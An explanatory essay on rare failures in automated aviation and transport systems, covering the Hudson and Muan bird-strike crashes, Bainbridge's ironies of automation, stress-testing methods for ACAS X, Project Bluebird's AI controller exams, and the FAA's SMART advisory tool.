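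Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 500 cars each request help once an hour, and ten agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The agents receive about eight requests a minute and can answer 20. Now suppose an outage makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 20 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 200 cars moving. The other 300 are stopped at any given moment, and each waits about 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

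Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Smart Cities Dive reported that by 5 January 2026 Waymo was updating its cars with information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce confirmation requests, but it also removes some human checks. Whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often the agents had been correcting mistakes, which Waymo has not said.

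Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, want robotaxi operators to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). To get these permits, operators would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman said an earthquake would have been a more serious problem than the outage.

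Air traffic has less room for this kind of failure, because aircraft can't pull over and wait for a controller. Each go-around also uses an extra landing slot. The example runway can handle about 54.5 flights an hour and has 50 scheduled, so it can absorb four or five go-arounds an hour before the queue grows. If half of the flights are arrivals, a monitor would exceed that limit by rejecting more than about 15% of approaches, since some second attempts would fail too. The three landing-camera monitors described earlier rejected 41% of images between them, which would overload the runway if every rejection led to a go-around.

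## Handing the problem to controllers and pilots

When software reaches the limit of what it can handle, it usually passes the problem to a person. Designers rely on controllers and pilots as a last resort partly because people can use information that no sensor supplies. For example, if the cockpit lights don't confirm that the wheels are down, the pilot can fly low past the tower and ask the controller to look. Surveillance data does not include the position of the wheels, and nobody has to program the request in advance.

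People can also depart from a procedure that doesn't fit. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that written procedures cannot cover everything, so designers count on operators to fill the gaps. She thought it odd to train people to follow instructions when their judgement is the reason they are in the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault, although training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without that variation.

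Two bird strikes on airliners give some idea of what people can do with this freedom in a few minutes.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia with 155 people on board and flew into a flock of Canada geese. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) uses the aircraft's recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

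| Time | In the aircraft | Departure controller |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:11 | Geese hit both engines at 2,818 feet | Has no birds on his display |
| 15:27:21 | Captain starts the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, and takes the controls two seconds later | |
| 15:27:33 | Captain reports the loss of thrust and says he is turning back | Gives a heading towards LaGuardia and asks the tower to stop departures |
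| 15:28:05 | Captain declines and mentions the Hudson River | Offers runway 13 |
| 15:28:31 | Captain declines | Offers runway 31 |
| 15:28:46 | Captain doubts he can reach any runway and asks about Teterboro in New Jersey | Offers runway 4 |
| 15:29:21 | Captain says they can't do it, then that they will be in the Hudson | Offers runway 1 at Teterboro |
| 15:29:53 | About 250 feet above the river | Loses radar contact and suggests Newark, seven miles away |
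| 15:30:43 | Lands on the river | |

Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured. The controller knew which runways were free but very little about the engines. In 76 seconds he offered four runway options at two airports and left the choice to the pilots, because only they could judge how far the aircraft would glide.

Both men got the flight number wrong. The captain gave it as 1539, and the controller passed it to the tower as 1529 without saying where the aircraft was. He assumed that the tower's displays still showed its label. But he had already sent the label on to the next sector, as was normal, and the tower had chosen not to display labels for that sector. A colleague soon supplied the right number, but a tower controller still had to look for the aircraft by selecting unidentified targets one by one. The label reappeared only because the A320 passed close above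 a sightseeing helicopter, which set off a conflict alert. The confusion probably made no difference because the aircraft never came back, but it could have mattered a great deal if the aircraft had returned.

Nobody had warned the crew about the geese. Radar had picked up a string of echoes across the aircraft's path, but the controller had set his display to show only echoes that moved like aircraft. That setting was sensible, because showing the other echoes could have added about 645 marks a minute. In about 20 minutes around the strike, the radar recorded 14,614 echoes and classified 1,716 of them as moving like aircraft.

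The crew's checklist for losing both engines did not fit the situation either. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. The checklist required flying at 300 knots so that the airflow would turn the engines and help them restart, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. It also required two 30-second pauses, which together would have taken more than a quarter of the remaining flight. The crew completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water.

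The captain's most useful improvisation was starting the auxiliary power unit about ten seconds after the strike, long before the checklist called for it. The NTSB found that this kept the electrical supply going and preserved the flight computers' protection against stalling. If he had followed the checklist in order, he would not have reached that step in time. But he had 19,663 hours of flying experience, so his response may not show what an average pilot would do.

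### Could the aircraft have reached a runway?

The investigators had pilots fly the same emergency in an Airbus simulator. When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts.

| Destination | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 2 of 6 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 5 of 7 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 1 of 2 |

These pilots had a large advantage because they knew beforehand that both engines would fail and what they were supposed to do. A real crew has to work out what has happened and choose a response, so the team also tried a return to runway 13 after a 35-second delay, and that attempt failed.

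One failed attempt is weak evidence, since a manoeuvre that works 95% of the time still fails once in 20. But pilots who turned at once failed nearly half the time, and waiting can only have made the glide harder. A turn back would also have taken the aircraft over Manhattan, with nowhere else to land if it fell short. The NTSB concluded that the river gave the people on board the best chance of surviving, and the trials support that, though there were few of them.

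The captain did less well at controlling his speed. He later said he had stayed safely above the lowest recommended speed, but the recorder showed he was 15 to 19 knots below it over the last 200 feet. The aircraft came down faster as a result, and the impact damaged the fuselage. Investigators blamed his workload and stress, which can narrow a person's attention to whatever seems most threatening.

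Automation made the pilots' job harder. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but Airbus had given ground-proximity warnings priority over it, and the proximity system produced 15 alerts in the last minute and a half. Another Airbus checklist for landing on water included a step to turn those alerts off, but Airbus left that step out when it moved its water-landing steps into the engine-failure checklist in 2005.

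### Jeju Air 2216

The crew of Jeju Air 2216 had slightly longer and did reach a runway. Their Boeing 737 was arriving at Muan from Bangkok on 29 December 2024. The times below come from *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, on the regional Kazakhstan news site Мой ГОРОД, so the exact seconds are less certain than those for the Hudson landing.

The controller cleared the aircraft to land at 8:54 and a few minutes later warned the crew about birds. At 8:58:11 the pilots were discussing a flock below them. Seconds later they broke off the landing, and the aircraft hit birds as it climbed. Both engines kept running but vibrated, and the right one gave off flames and thick black smoke. At 8:58:45, 34 seconds after discussing the flock, the pilots shut down the left engine. Five seconds later both flight recorders stopped.

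At 8:58:56 the crew declared an emergency and reported the strike. They asked to land from the opposite direction, and the controller cleared them for runway 19. The aircraft landed on its belly with the wheels up, about 1.2 kilometres along the runway. It slid off the far end, hit a concrete structure at 9:02:57 and caught fire. Two flight attendants survived.

The crew's choice of which engine to shut down is the most disputed part. Preliminary findings raised the possibility that they shut down the less damaged one, according to FlyMag's *Jeju Air Flight 2216*. Victims' families and pilots' unions objected that investigators were focusing too much on the crew before examining other causes, including the tower's warning and the airport's bird control. Investigators found feathers and blood in both engines, so the pilots may not have had an easy choice between a good engine and a bad one.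 The recorders have no data after 8:58:50, which makes it much harder to establish what the pilots did next or why the wheels were up.

Investigators had expected to publish a final report by June 2026. They evidently missed that date, because on 20 July the investigation board's new chairman promised to move the inquiry along quickly (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*). 프레시안's autumn 2026 article *제주항공 참사 유해 재수색 8개월 만에 종료…총 1832점 수습* mentions no final report. The families were then still protesting that nobody had taken responsibility.

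In August, police sought indictments of seven transport ministry officials (WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026). The case concerns false statements in press releases about the crash. According to 안 (*600일 기다렸는데… 무안참사 첫 송치는 허위 보도자료 작성 국토부 공무원*, 2026), police had not yet referred anyone to prosecutors over the cause of the crash.

### The concrete beyond the runway

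The structure is much less disputed. It held the localizer, an antenna that helps pilots line up with the runway, and stood 199 metres beyond the runway's end. Anything within 240 metres has to break when an aircraft hits it, according to Up in the Sky's *Ministerie geeft toe* (2026).

The investigation board commissioned a computer simulation of the crash without the structure. KBS World's *Crash de Jeju Air* reports that the aircraft would have slid for about 770 metres (Up in the Sky gives 630 metres) and stopped without a severe impact, and that all 179 people who died could have survived. A breakable mount would also have prevented serious injuries. The engineers finished the simulation in August 2025, but the public learned of it only when an opposition lawmaker's office released the findings in January 2026. The ministry had insisted that the structure was legal but, according to KBS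 World, has since admitted that the airport should have replaced it with a breakable one during an upgrade in 2020.

State auditors found that the ministry had chosen a 2.4-metre-high concrete mound to save money. Origo's *179-en haltak meg a repülőgép-balesetben, súlyos szabálytalanságot tárt fel a vizsgálat* (2026) describes their report, which lists 14 substandard installations at eight airports. Officials had certified for up to 22 years that such installations met the rules. The auditors also found shortcomings in bird-strike prevention.

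The number of deaths is a poor measure of how well a crew coped. If the simulation is right, everyone on Flight 2216 could have survived the same landing, with the same decisions by the pilots, on a runway with a breakable antenna. People might now see the flight much as they see Flight 1549. Survival on the Hudson also depended on things the crew did not control. It was daylight with ten miles of visibility, the aircraft happened to carry equipment for flights over water, and the first ferry arrived within about four minutes.

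### Why taking over is hard

Both crews were already flying their planes when the birds hit. A controller who has spent months watching software run a runway would start from a worse position. Bainbridge explained why in a paper about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and occasionally has to take over when it fails.

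Citing laboratory studies from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and the operator is unlikely to do so after the system has worked well for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

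The operator also loses track of the situation. A person in active control remembers what they have predicted, decided and ruled out as well as the raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

In the gull example, the crew's response and the margin for climbing take up 25 of the 77 seconds, which leaves the controller 52 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and speak. If understanding it takes 35 seconds, the delay that the NTSB allowed the pilots of Flight 1549, 17 seconds remain for noticing and speaking. A controller who had been handling both jets would need much less time to understand the problem, because they would already know what the jets were doing.

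People also recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and the finer points of a physical skill deteriorate without practice. An emergency then demands unusual actions from someone who is out of practice. Recent practice can help a lot. The first officer of Flight 1549 had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had just finished training on it, and he told investigators that this was why he found the right checklist at once.

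Better automation makes the lack of practice worse. Suppose a flock appears in 1 of every 10,000 movements on the example runway, and each controller handles a fifth of its traffic.

| Share of flocks the software handles | Time between flocks for each controller |
|---|---|
| None | 8 weeks |
| 95% | 3 years |
| 99% | 15 years |

A controller could spend half a career at the 99% tower and deal with only one flock. The flocks left to controllers would probably be the difficult ones, too. This is why Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training. She also worried that the first generation of automated systems depended on operators who had learned to do the job by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

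Her paper argues from other people's research and includes no new experiment. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three fields and concluded that the problems persist although the technology has become faster and more reliable. Case studies can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Tower controllers still make most decisions themselves, so fading skill is mainly a concern for future towers, but relying on an alarm that stays silent is already a problem.

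### What training and design can do

Simulator practice is the usual remedy for fading skill, but an airline or a tower can rehearse only the failures it has thought of. US Airways' training exercise for the loss of both engines started at 25,000 feet, and the instructors always let the pilots restart at least one engine, so the pilots never had to practise landing without power. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for situations that nobody can specify. The captain of Flight 1549 similarly credited training that taught him to keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as he could.

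She also proposed letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. In a control tower, this would keep controllers in practice with ordinary traffic, but few of them would encounter a flock of birds during those periods.

Bainbridge also proposed changes to the machine. Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes and to fail obviously. By that standard, the British flight-plan system, which shut itself down, failed better than the LaGuardia runway alarm, which did not sound. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, she wanted the machine to do it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential, and that engineers should not build the system if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were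 unacceptable.

An aircraft on final approach falls between these cases. It can't shut down, but its crew can gain time with a go-around, a manoeuvre they have practised until it is almost automatic. The Muan crew appear to have started one within seconds of noticing the flock, and it took them through the birds with the engines at high power. A well-practised response is quick partly because the crew don't stop to check whether it suits the situation.

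### People fail in rare events too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that unaided people also have a poor record. The controllers at Calgary dropped a bird warning that was still needed. The controller at LaGuardia, who was also handling taxiway traffic, cleared a fire truck into the path of a jet. At Muan, officials under no time pressure certified a dangerous structure for years. It would be unreasonable to reject a system for missing some flocks if the controller it assists misses more.

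But famous cases can't settle which is better. People remember Flight 1549 because it ended well, and LaGuardia and Muan because they ended badly. When controllers or pilots prevent an accident in the ordinary course of work, they leave little record of it, so accident records include their failures but omit most of their successes. Software can look more reliable than it is if a person quietly corrects its mistakes and the operator then reports how many movements passed without incident.

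A fair comparison would give people and software the same cases and the same information. This mattered in the simulator trials, where the pilots who could turn immediately reached a runway about half the time and the one who had to wait did not. A program told from the start that the engines could not be restarted would have the same unfair advantage as the pilots who turned at once. The real crew did not know this, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines.

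The standard also has to be one that people can meet. Airbus had shown that the A320 could survive a water landing if it descended at an angle of about half a degree. In the simulator, pilots who had not just been through a bird strike aimed for that angle 12 times and missed it 11 times, with angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The only success came from an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. The captain came down at 3.4 degrees, which was steep but within the range that other pilots managed.

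Neither the person alone nor the software alone is what an airport would actually use. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Let *m* be the share of flocks that the software catches, and *r* the share of its misses that the controller catches while relying on it. Then:

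share caught together = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

Suppose a controller working alone catches 90% of flocks.

| Software catches (*m*) | Controller catches of the rest (*r*) | Caught together |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 97% |
| 80% | 40% | 88% |

The first row assumes that the controller stays as alert as before and that the flocks the software misses are no harder to see than others. The other rows drop that assumption. With *r* at 40%, software that catches 80% of flocks leaves the airport slightly worse off than having no software, and it helps only if it catches more than 83%. These figures are invented, but they show that separate tests of the controller and the software aren't enough to work out their combined performance. Researchers have to measure *r* directly, with controllers who have used the software long enough to trust it.

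That experiment would need many controllers, because each can be surprised only once. After the first staged failure, they will be watching for another. If 10 of 12 controllers caught the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%. Researchers would need about 200 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a tower where controllers catch 90% of failures from one where they catch 80%, and the FAA's trial of bird displays had only six controllers. Measuring response times would take fewer people, because a time gives more information than a yes or no. Response times are also more useful for a jet on final approach, provided that researchers count a controller who never notices as a failure instead of leaving that person out of the average.

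## Testing for rare events and approving the system

By the rule of three, the example runway would need about 91 years of traffic without a failure to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10 million movements. Engineers therefore use simulations, which can run much faster than real time. But if flocks are as rare in the simulation as at the airport, only 1 in 10,000 simulated movements will test how the system handles them.

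Testers can instead make flocks common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If *p* is the real probability of a situation, *q* its probability in the simulation and *N* the number of simulated movements, then:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *p*/*q* over all failures

Suppose flocks appear in 1 of 10,000 real movements but in half of 2,000 simulated ones. The system fails in 20 of the 1,000 simulated movements with a flock and in none of the others. Each failure is weighted by the real flock rate divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 20 × 0.0002/2,000, or 1 in 500,000 movements. Seeing 20 such failures at the real frequency would take about 10 million movements. If flocks are ten times as common as assumed, the actual failure rate would be ten times the estimate.

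### Searching for likely failures

Importance sampling still draws each situation at random, whereas adaptive stress testing uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to look for weaknesses in ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system the FAA was then developing to replace TCAS. Like TCAS, ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or level off, and the pilots fly the aircraft. Its designers computed its logic with an optimisation program instead of training it on recorded examples.

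The method has five steps:

1. Build a simulator. Here, each aircraft had sensors, a prototype of ACAS X, a simulated pilot and a model of how the aircraft moves, updated once a second.
2. Choose the disturbances, meaning the things that chance can change. The team varied how pilots changed speed, climbed and turned when they were not following an advisory. A statistical model learned from US radar records gave each change a probability.
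3. Define a failure. The team used a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
4. Run an encounter and score it.
5. Use the score to choose the disturbances for the next run, and repeat up to 2,000 times for each starting situation.

If *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, the score is:

score = Σₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ) + *R* if the aircraft nearly collide, or − *d* if they do not

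*R* is a fixed reward, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance term gives a narrow miss a better score than a wide one, which guides the search toward failures before it has found any.

The logarithms steer the search towards more likely failures. Suppose one route to a near-collision needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in a million, while another needs three in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The logarithms add up to −13.8 for the first route and −11.7 for the second. The search therefore ranks the second route higher, as it is eight times as likely.

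The search program treats an encounter as a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. At each point, it follows the branch with the highest value of:

average score so far + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the branch, and *c* is a constant. With *c* at 100, as in these tests, a branch tried once in 100 visits gets a bonus of 215, and one tried 50 times gets 30. The program therefore returns to promising branches while still trying the others. The program had no access to the internal workings of ACAS X, so it controlled the seeds from which the simulator generates random numbers. Repeating the same seeds reproduces an encounter up to a chosen moment, and a new seed changes what happens after that.

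### What the search found in ACAS X

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft situations found none. The team started with aircraft that were likely to come close and then searched for chance events that would lead to a near-collision, so these results are not failure rates. In separate simulations of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 4,600 for TCAS.

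Several failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and in some encounters the aircraft crossed in altitude during those seconds, so one began its climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that the search can uncover real faults.

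Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction, which is very unlikely. ACAS X could prevent some of these by intervening earlier, but it would then raise more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters where only one of them failed. Out of 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS failed. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

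This kind of comparison suits software updates. The 2021 version of the British flight-plan program lacked a check that the 2018 version had. Searching for plans that only the newer version mishandled might have exposed the omission before a real plan did.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a system is safe. In the other 82 two-aircraft situations, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the program may have missed one. Formal verification, which checks every possibility in a mathematical model, can rule out failures, but engineers usually have to simplify a large system first.

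### Learning from one airline's collapse

Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance. After a rare failure, investigators may have neither of these and only a few days of records from the failure itself. Researchers at MIT developed a method called CalNF for this situation and applied it to the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022.

The collapse began on 21 December with severe winter weather around Denver and spread through the airline's network over the next ten days. It stranded more than 2 million passengers and cost $750 million, according to Quality Digest's *Learning How to Predict Rare Kinds of Failures* (2025), a reprint from MIT News. The pilots' union emphasised poor crew management, while journalists emphasised the airline's point-to-point network, in which aircraft fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub.

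CalNF combines the few records of the failure with the much larger set from normal operations to infer possible causes. It uses a normalizing flow, a model that turns simple random numbers into realistic data through a series of reversible steps. If developers trained the model only on the disrupted days, it could memorise their accidental details. If they relied too heavily on ordinary days, it could make the collapse look only slightly worse than normal. CalNF includes regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits a small number of examples.

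Bayes' rule is the usual way to reason from an effect back to its cause:

probability of a cause given the failure ∝ how common the cause is × how often it leads to the failure

As an invented example, suppose crews are out of position on 2% of days, aircraft are short on 4%, and the two problems never occur together. If a simulation shows that the first problem leads to a collapse 30% of the time and the second 5% of the time, misplaced crews would cause a collapse on 0.6% of days and aircraft shortages on 0.2%. After a collapse, there is then a 75% chance that misplaced crews caused it and a 25% chance that an aircraft shortage did.

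*Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (2025) gives two aims for the Southwest study. One was to identify which conditions in the network differed from ordinary days during the collapse. This can narrow down the possible causes, but a condition that changed during the collapse did not necessarily cause it. With only one collapse to study, it is also hard to separate the effects of conditions that changed together.

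The other aim was to build a model that generates more examples of disrupted conditions, so that planners can stress-test new schedules and recovery plans. This would be useful for flocks too. An airport with detailed recordings of one badly handled flock could generate variations on it, although they would all be based on that one event.

### A simulator without birds

Neither method can find a cause that its model leaves out. In the Southwest example, the two listed causes would still share 100% of the probability even if the real cause was a failed telephone line to the crew schedulers. If a runway simulator contains only aircraft and vehicles, no search can reveal a failure caused by gulls.

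The ACAS X tests had omissions of this kind. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a failure that required a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the advisory. Lee and colleagues suggested adding random variation to the sensors and the pilots' responses in future work.

A developer who adds birds to a runway simulator has to decide how the flocks behave, as with synthetic training examples. The search also needs a probability for each behaviour, and the simulator must reproduce what each sensor would detect.

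Wrong probabilities can also skew the search. If the developer sets the probability of a flock 100 times too low, every failure involving a flock scores 4.6 points lower, and the search may return a less likely failure instead. The search is still valuable because the developer only has to think of including birds, and does not have to guess which combination of flock, traffic and timing will make the system fail.

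### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It tests programs that do a controller's job of deciding which instructions to give to aircraft. So far, it has tested them only in simulation.

The tests take place in a digital twin, a simulation built from a real system's data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which reproduces the high-altitude airspace that NATS manages from its London Area Control Centre. The project has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A program can control one or more sectors while the twin replays recorded traffic in the others. The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so a year of that sector's traffic takes about a week.

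The twin predicts how aircraft move by adding machine-learned corrections to a standard physics model. It draws the corrections at random from a distribution fitted to past flights, so two identical aircraft can respond differently to the same instruction. Without this variation, a machine-learned controller could learn the simulator's exact paths and then do badly with real traffic.

In one of several tests of the twin's accuracy, the team compared its predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real flights. The twin's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. Even the twin's smaller error, if it lasted two minutes, would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude, which is more than the training course's minimum vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

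The researchers also checked whether the twin produced a realistic range of descents. The share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending differed from the real share by at most about 16 percentage points. No regulator has set a limit for how large this difference can be.

The team also made a more direct check using training exercises. They gave simulated aircraft the same instructions that trainee controllers had given in the NATS college's simulator, then compared the paths. Instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically would have little effect on which aircraft came into conflict. Average errors were well below these limits in all 31 practice exercises.

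*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) organises this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended use.

### What the AI controllers achieved

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new trainees to test AI programs in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Developers can use the practice exercises freely, but the three exams are hidden from the programs until the assessment. An instructor watches each 30-minute exam and grades each skill on a four-point scale. A separate assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. A program must pass in every skill. The tests cover safety, controlling,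 planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but leave out radio communication and human factors.

Two programs have taken the exams, and neither was built with machine learning. Hawk follows rules that developers wrote after interviewing controllers, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to plan routes and altitudes.

| Program and exam date | Skills passed | Skills failed |
|---|---|---|
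| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved because the assessors explained what was wrong. For example, after they criticised its short-term planning, the developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

When grading safety, the human assessors found problems that a count of losses of separation would have missed. They reported no such losses by either program, so both would have received a perfect score. But trainees must issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and a pilot responds slowly. The assessor recorded six occasions when Hawk failed to do this and one when it gave an unsafe instruction.

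Instructors do not always agree, however. When at least seven of them graded each of 19 recorded runs, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They were about as consistent when grading programs as when grading human trainees. Combining several reports before the final decision should reduce the effect of one unusually strict or lenient instructor.

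None of the published exam objectives is specifically about emergencies, and the assurance case excludes data on emergency, military and police aircraft. Developers can already set up events such as radio failures or cabin decompressions in the twin by hand, and Pepper and colleagues plan to automate this. But the twin does not model runways in detail, so developers cannot yet use it to test any program on the gulls.

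Passing the exams would mean less for a program than for a person. A trainee who handles ordinary traffic well also knows what a fire is, can ask a colleague for help and still has years of training ahead. An examiner can reasonably rely on this without testing it. Hawk has only the rules its developers wrote, so three routine exercises provide little evidence about how it would handle anything else. The project has also developed machine-learned controllers, some using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and the same objection will apply when they take the exams.

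### Binding rules and guidance

The regulations for training human controllers are detailed and binding. The basic course follows UK Regulation 2015/340, and NATS links each exam objective to a legal requirement. But regulators have mostly published principles for machine learning. In January 2026, Pepper and colleagues wrote that no detailed standards had been published for machine learning in air traffic management. The table groups the main documents by status.

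| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| UK Regulation 2015/340 | Binding | Training human controllers |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 (2024) | Guidance with draft objectives | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| FAA *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) | High-level principles | Safety assurance for AI |
| CAA *Building Trust in AI* (2024) | High-level principles | AI in aviation |
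| SAE/EUROCAE ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft industry standard, apparently unfinished in January 2026 | Developing machine-learned aviation products |

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, goes into the most detail. Keane and colleagues describe how its draft objectives would apply to a system like theirs. Developers would define the operating domain and show that their data are complete and representative of that domain. They would also keep training and testing data separate, estimate the uncertainty of predictions and monitor whether the system stays within the domain. The digital twin could then warn a program that its predictions were no longer reliable, and the program could hand control back to a person.

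One suggested way to check data coverage is to divide the operating domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and see whether each box contains enough examples. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the number of boxes grows very quickly. Ten conditions with ten ranges each make 10 billion boxes, so 20 million records could fill at most 0.2% of them. Many of the empty boxes will be impossible combinations, and developers would have to distinguish these from combinations that are rare but dangerous. The data can also appear complete when it contains no flocks of birds, if nobody listed birds as a condition.

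Developers can comply with rules on the operating domain by excluding emergencies from it. This is honest and often sensible for a new system, but emergencies still happen. A regulator therefore also needs evidence that the monitor will detect when the system has left its domain, and that a person or a fallback can take over in time.

The EASA paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them as a team. Keane and colleagues place the Bluebird controllers between Level 2 and Level 3, which covers advanced automation with little or no supervision. The most autonomous versions would therefore fall partly outside even this guidance. It is also unclear whether regulators should assess the digital twin and the AI controllers separately or together, because new problems may appear when they interact.

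*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the US FAA generally already has the legal power to regulate AI in air traffic control and on board aircraft, but that its procedures for software assurance, testing, training and data management needed updating. The FAA's power to demand evidence is of limited use without an agreed test that can produce that evidence.

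SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards organisations, have a joint group working on that problem. Their draft standard covers the process of developing machine-learned products. Such standards are voluntary unless a regulator recognises them or makes them mandatory, but companies often follow them because they offer an accepted way to show that a product meets the rules.

### SMART goes live

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a machine-learned tool for managing traffic flow, around three Washington-area airports. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. The developer, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

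SMART is only an advisory tool. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse its output and send recommendations to the national command center, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to act on them, and controllers remain responsible for separation. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

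Like other flow management, SMART could not help the two jets in the gull example. But its data include runway closures, so it might help reroute later flights once somebody had closed the runway and recorded the closure.

Before the launch, Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, said that the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, replied in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the software does the calculations while a human traffic manager makes every decision. He invited critics to look at the technology.

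Buckendorf is right that SMART does not control aircraft, and this makes a dangerous failure much less likely. But a traffic manager can reject a bad recommendation only if they can recognise it, which is difficult when it depends on 200 data streams. A poor forecast could also send too many flights through one area and add to the controllers' work there. The recommendations therefore need to be tested even though a person reviews them.

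Dave Riley, a controller who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the FAA, was less worried about safety than about exaggerated promises. He called SMART "a step in the right direction" but doubted it would do much to ease the controller shortage. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The union therefore declined to comment on the tool's likely effect on its members.

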